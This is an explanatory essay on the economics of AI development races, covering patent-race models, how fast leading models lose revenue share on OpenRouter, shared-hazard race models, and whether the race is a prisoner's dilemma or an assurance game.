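Suppose two companies are racing for a patent that only the first to finish will get, and both can work equally fast. If one is slightly ahead and the other cannot overtake it, the follower will lose whatever it spends, so it should quit at once. The leader can then slow down. A small early lead can therefore end a race that would have been very expensive if the companies had stayed level, although both may spend heavily at the start to get that lead.

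In a patent race, the follower should continue if it has a good enough chance of leapfrogging the leader, which means overtaking it through a breakthrough. Suppose the patent is worth $100 billion and another year of research costs $10 billion. A follower with a 15% chance of winning that year should stay in, but one with a 5% chance should drop out unless the year's work also improves its later chances. The leader has to keep spending as long as the follower stays in.

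AI looks more like a race with leapfrogging. Followers have repeatedly matched a leading model within months, partly by using the leader's published methods and its models' answers. The race may also have no finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, distinguishes a race to a particular technology from a perpetual race to stay ahead. In a perpetual race, companies have the most reason to hurry when the gap between them is small. The researchers also point out that being first is not always an advantage, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market.

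### How quickly a new model loses its customers

The advantage of releasing the best model has been very brief on the model marketplace OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the revenue of individual model versions there from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical leading version lost half its initial share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4% of that initial share after a year.

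Newer versions from other companies took about four-fifths of the share that older versions lost, and price competition explained almost none of the loss. The older versions had not deteriorated. In the paper's model, a version's share falls at a rate equal to customers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by how fast its rivals' capabilities grow. This formula matched the average rate of decline across twelve uses, such as programming and translation, but the rates varied widely from one use to another. Leading versions lost half their share of programming in nine weeks but kept their share of translation.

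A developer that releases nothing new therefore soon loses its position. But the size of its reward for a small improvement depends on its current market share. In the kind of demand model the paper uses, that reward is proportional to

*s* × (1 − *s*) × market revenue,

where *s* is the developer's share. If a rival's new model cuts *s* from 20% to 10%, the reward falls by 44%. As in the simple contest, a rival's success gives a small competitor less reason to spend. However, revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, more than enough to make up for such a loss of share. Growing demand could thus have kept developers investing even when rivals' releases were lowering their market shares.

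Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little in the race to develop models, while the BIS finds too much investment in AI. Some of a developer's revenue comes from its rivals, which encourages too much investment, but customers also receive benefits that the developer can't charge for, which encourages too little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the revenue taken from rivals is three-quarters of the value of those benefits, so society gains more from the investment than the developer does.

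This estimate makes the common assumption that customers who leave one model spread across the others in proportion to their popularity. If they instead mostly switch among a few nearly identical leading models, an improvement takes more revenue from rivals and the conclusion could reverse. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, by changing one line of text.

The two papers could both be right, because they study different assets. Companies might build too many data centres while spending too little on improving the models that run in them.

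### Races that could end in disaster

Fudenberg and Koh add a shared danger. In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, from zero up to a fixed maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. If the more capable system gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

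If profits would grow by 20% a year with both firms racing, and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, slowing to match safety would reduce growth by ten percentage points a year. If racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster, both firms do better by holding back when that risk is above about 10%.

The firms may still not hold back. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome in the model. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the danger is high, only restraint is stable.

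Even when firms exercise restraint, the one that is behind goes as fast as it can, because the danger depends only on the more advanced system and catching up doesn't add to it. The leader may race a certain distance beyond what is safe and then pause. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

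Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power between research and other uses as AI advances from being able to automate machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when the laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff. The common rule also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

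The racing figures of 18 months and 75% are assumptions, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would choose to put half their compute into research. To choose this, they must accept 8.3 percentage points of added risk, measured as a cumulative hazard, for every month they save. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger explain 0.75 points, so in the model the prize accounts for the rest. With different assumptions about speed or danger, the contest would explain a different share. If the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the model fit.

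Under Gan's formula for arrival times, extending the period from 18 months to 69 would also require laboratories to cut the share of compute used for research from 50% to roughly 0.06%. Halving that share would extend the period only to about 22 months, because computing power keeps growing.

Gan calculates that if one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, although he warns that this depends on how the prize works. In the simple contest among four firms, by contrast, the others spend more when one spends less. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to leave the pace of the race unchanged, because it requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

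Neither model explains companies' spending on chips. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost. In Gan's, computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

If each of the four firms in the simple contest must choose between spending $187.5 billion and spending half as much, the contest is the kind of prisoner's dilemma that Goswami described. The table gives one firm's expected profit in billions of dollars.

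| The other three firms | This firm spends half | This firm spends the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| All spend half | 156 | 213 |
| All spend the full amount | 49 | 63 |

Full spending is better for a firm in both rows, yet every firm would prefer the $156 billion it gets when all four spend half to the $63 billion it gets when all four spend in full. If firms can choose any amount, a firm does best by spending $249 billion when its rivals hold back and $187.5 billion when they don't. Because no single choice is best in every case, the game is no longer strictly a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms still end up worse off than if they had all spent less.

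Patent races fit the label less well, since a follower that cannot win should stop. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't fit it either when the danger is intermediate, because each firm then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, which economists call an assurance game. If the danger is low enough, both firms earn more by racing than by holding back, so they face no dilemma, although a disaster may harm outsiders.

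The difference matters for the leaders who said they would slow down if others did. In an assurance game, a company would slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would support a binding agreement but break a voluntary one. A leader's public support for a joint pause doesn't show which game the company is in, because it would make sense in both.

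According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other and would all gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot from failing to. Cooperation is also more likely if a company would lose little by being the only one to cooperate and gain little by being the only one to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model can lose half its revenue share in twelve weeks, which suggests that a company could lose a lot by holding back alone. But customers who can leave so easily can also come back, so a short pause might do less lasting harm than those losses imply.

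*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how competition could push companies to race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to lose by achieving it. This happens when the market is above a critical size. Below that size, companies still race, but they expect to gain.

### Fitting a model to the spending record

The example of four firms and a $1,000 billion prize produces almost exactly the total that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. This match is not evidence that a contest caused the spending, because nobody can observe the prize and a modeller can choose one that gives any total. A prize of $973 billion, for example, would exactly match a planned total of $730 billion. The model would still not explain why Amazon planned to spend about 50% more than Meta, unless the modeller also gave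 the companies different costs or prizes.

Contest models are also a poor guide to the order of events. Because firms in the simplest one anticipate their rivals, they reach their full spending at once instead of waiting to copy a successful AI model. Rivalry could therefore produce high spending without the imitation described in histories of AlexNet, GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

A model without rivalry can fit the same rise in spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology companies spent in 2025 and the forecast that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. They explain the increase by a possible boom in productivity, and choose the size of the boom to match investment projected through 2027. They find that the investment data are compatible with anything from 5 to 58 percentage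 points of additional economic growth by 2030.
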